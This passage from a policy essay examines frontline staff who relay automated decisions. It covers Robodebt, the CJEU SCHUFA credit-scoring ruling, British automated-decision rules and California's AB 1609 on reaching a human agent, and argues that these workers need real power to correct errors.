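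Those staff could still have been sued. Shoppers can sue someone who unlawfully searches or detains them even if they suffer no injury, and the employer would usually have to pay. Many American states let shopkeepers briefly detain anyone they reasonably suspect of theft. An employee might argue that the alert gave her reasonable grounds, but that argument would be weak if the picture plainly showed somebody else.

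### Defending debts that people did not owe

The best evidence on staff who know the computer is wrong comes from Australia. From 2015 the government used a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed benefit overpayments. It compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the benefits service, with annual pay data from the tax office, and relied heavily on spreading the annual figure evenly over the year. The tool used fixed arithmetic and did not learn from data.

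Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, claims benefits and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. Her annual pay of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system treats her as having earned that much in every fortnight she was on benefits and calculates that she owes money. People in her position had to disprove the debt themselves, with payslips that might be several years old.

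The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that income averaging produced inaccurate results and broke social security law. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, and in 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland until July 2017, told the inquiry that the older system used averaging sparingly and had staff check any mismatch between the tax data and a person's declared income, The Canberra Times reported. Robodebt moved that work to the person who received the debt notice. Staff no longer checked the calculation, but they still had to explain it to people who called.

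Many of them could not have done this well. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes a department that hired short-term staff to cope with the number of enquiries, though they lacked the necessary knowledge. At times its letters gave no phone number, and people who got through often could not settle the matter by phone or at an office. Some staff described a culture of fear and intimidation in anonymous submissions to the inquiry, according to Riotact (2023), a Canberra news site. These accounts are witness evidence, not findings, though Taylor gave hers publicly.

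Taylor did what a worker with doubts should do and took her evidence as far as the head of the department, but nothing changed, according to *Robodebt a 'stain on Australia's soul'*, a minister's article from the Department of Social Services. A health advisor who consults a nurse needs an answer about one caller, whereas Taylor needed someone to stop the scheme, and senior officials had strong reasons not to. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists among Holmes's observations the lengths to which public servants went to oblige ministers who wanted savings. A right to escalate does little good if the person at the top of the chain is committed to the tool.

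In response, Holmes recommended that the benefits agency consult frontline workers properly when it designs a programme, and that managers have a process for reviewing and answering their feedback. She also recommended more social workers, to support staff as well as recipients, and that senior executives spend time in frontline jobs. Another recommendation was that the agency not start or continue recovering a debt while the person disputed it, unless the law expressly allowed it. Under that rule, a worker who could not cancel a debt could at least have stopped the collection by recording a dispute during the call. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, reports that the government accepted all the recommendations it counted, at least in principle.

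The official findings of wrongdoing concern people far senior to the staff who answered the phones. SBS, a public broadcaster, reported that a code of conduct inquiry found 12 breaches by one former department head and 13 by another. The NACC (2026), Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, concluded that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One of the two had intentionally misled officers of another department who were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone. But the findings came years after the scheme ended, and frontline staff answered the calls in the meantime.

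### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects customers by restricting decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them to a similar degree. It covers fixed rules as well as trained models, unlike California's AB 1979 or the EU's AI Act. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the customer requires it, a law authorises it or the customer explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the customer can still ask for a human to intervene, put their side and contest the outcome.

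Organisations often avoided the article by placing an employee between the computer and the customer. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made that much harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a number and that the banks made the decisions.

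Article 22 applies to a decision about an individual that is solely automated and has legal or similarly serious effects, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). The court had to decide whether a score counts as a decision, and it relied on the German judges' description of how banks behaved. A low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the passage quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a barristers' commentary. The court held that if the bank draws strongly on the score, calculating the score is itself the automated decision. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court treated Article 22 as a ban in principle, so customers do not have to invoke it.

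The court was worried about a gap in protection, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had reached the credit score, and SCHUFA, which did know, would owe the customer no explanation. Triage advice relayed by staff has a similar gap.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as meaning that human involvement at the bank did not matter, because staff followed the scores for almost all applications. On that reading, a clerk who only tells a customer that his loan application has failed makes no difference to the bank's legal position, even if she signs the letter or says "we have decided".

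The bank's own records are likely to matter most. Suppose 1,000 people with scores below the cut-off apply to each of two banks. The first lends to four. Staff at the second look at payslips, ask about recent changes and lend to 200. The first bank clearly draws strongly on the score and the second probably doesn't, though the court set no percentage. A high rate of agreement isn't proof by itself, because a careful lender could agree with an accurate score nearly every time. That lender would need to show that its staff looked at other evidence, had time to think about it and could approve the loan despite the score.

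A clerk who only announces refusals can still tell the man that a credit score led to the refusal, tell him which agency produced the score, and pass his objection to a colleague who can reconsider. The GDPR gives him a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and she will probably be the first person he asks. She should not make up a reason. If she guesses that he earns too little when an old unpaid bill lowered his score, he may spend months fixing the wrong problem.

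The judgment could affect triage as well. If health advisors almost always follow a tool's rating, a court could decide that the rating is the decision. This is most plausible when the rating determines whether an ambulance comes. It is less plausible for advice to see a pharmacist, because the caller can still ignore it and go to A&E.

### The British test

The CJEU's later judgments do not bind British courts, and Parliament has since rewritten the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which includes credit scoring. The government can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

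Britain's data protection regulator has long advised organisations that token human involvement in AI decisions is not enough. Under its guidance, a reviewer must weigh the recommendation against other information and have the authority and competence to go against it. A clerk who only announces a refusal would fail that test, as would a health advisor who only relays a recommendation.

Britain restricts solely automated decisions less than the EU does. A British bank may generally make such a decision about a loan if it tells the customer, lets them make their case, and gives them a way to contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter rules apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The British approach may be more honest for ordinary lending, because the bank has less reason to pretend that a clerk made the decision. But it also relies more on customers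 knowing their rights, and someone refused a loan at a counter may leave without contesting the decision.

### Must the human be able to change anything?

California has instead made it easier for customers to reach a person. Governor Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which may not pass off a customer service chatbot as a human and must let customers ask for a person during business hours. The business then has to make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. After that, no single wait should exceed 15 minutes, and all waits combined, including queues for escalation, should not exceed an hour.

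Rick Chavez Zbur, who introduced the bill, said at the time that people deserve a human "who can understand their situation and help solve the problem" (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). The enacted law is less ambitious. It defines a customer service agent only as a natural person who provides direct customer service or support for the business. The agent does not need the power to give a refund, correct an account or find someone who can, so an agent could lawfully type the customer's question into the same chatbot and read out the answer.

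Lawmakers also weakened the bill by dropping a five-minute limit and a required process for complaints from customers who could not get help, as the version history in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows. Only public prosecutors can enforce the final version, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The larger penalty is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, though repeated violations would add up. Hospitals are exempt for communications about care, booking and billing.

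Another California law, AB 578, requires food delivery apps to offer a human representative when automated systems cannot resolve a customer's problem, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). This suggests that the representative should be able to do more than the automated system, but a company could still give its representatives very little power.

Businesses have reasons to limit what their agents can do. Generous agents cost money, dishonest customers would keep calling until they found one, and two people with the same complaint would get different answers. But the risks are much smaller than in triage. If an agent wrongly refunds a C$650 fare, the airline loses C$650, whereas a patient could die if a health advisor wrongly cancels an ambulance. A company can also set limits, for example by letting agents refund up to a fixed sum and sending larger claims to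 a supervisor, but there is no safe equivalent for a patient with chest pain.

In the cases above, a fairly small power in the right hands might have prevented much of the harm.

| Worker | What she could have known | Power that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Airline phone agent | The real refund policy | To honour the chatbot's answer, and report it as wrong |
| Rite Aid employee | That the picture showed someone else | To dismiss the alert, with a manager checking that staff report false ones |
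| Centrelink worker | That averaging misstated the person's income | To pause collection until someone checked the payslips |
| Bank clerk | Perhaps only that the score was low | To send the application to someone who could approve it |

The first three workers could have spotted the error without professional training, so the argument for letting them act on it is stronger than it is for call handlers in triage. The bank clerk is closer to a health advisor, because she can't see why the score is low and needs to pass the case on. An employer can undo these powers by punishing staff who use them, as the alleged nH Predict target at UnitedHealth suggests.

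A law like AB 1609 could address this, without setting how generous companies must be, by requiring that the person who answers either has the power to change the outcome or can pass the customer, within a set time, to someone who does. The limits on escalation queues already account for some cases moving up, so the law would only need to add that someone at the end of the queue has the power to act.
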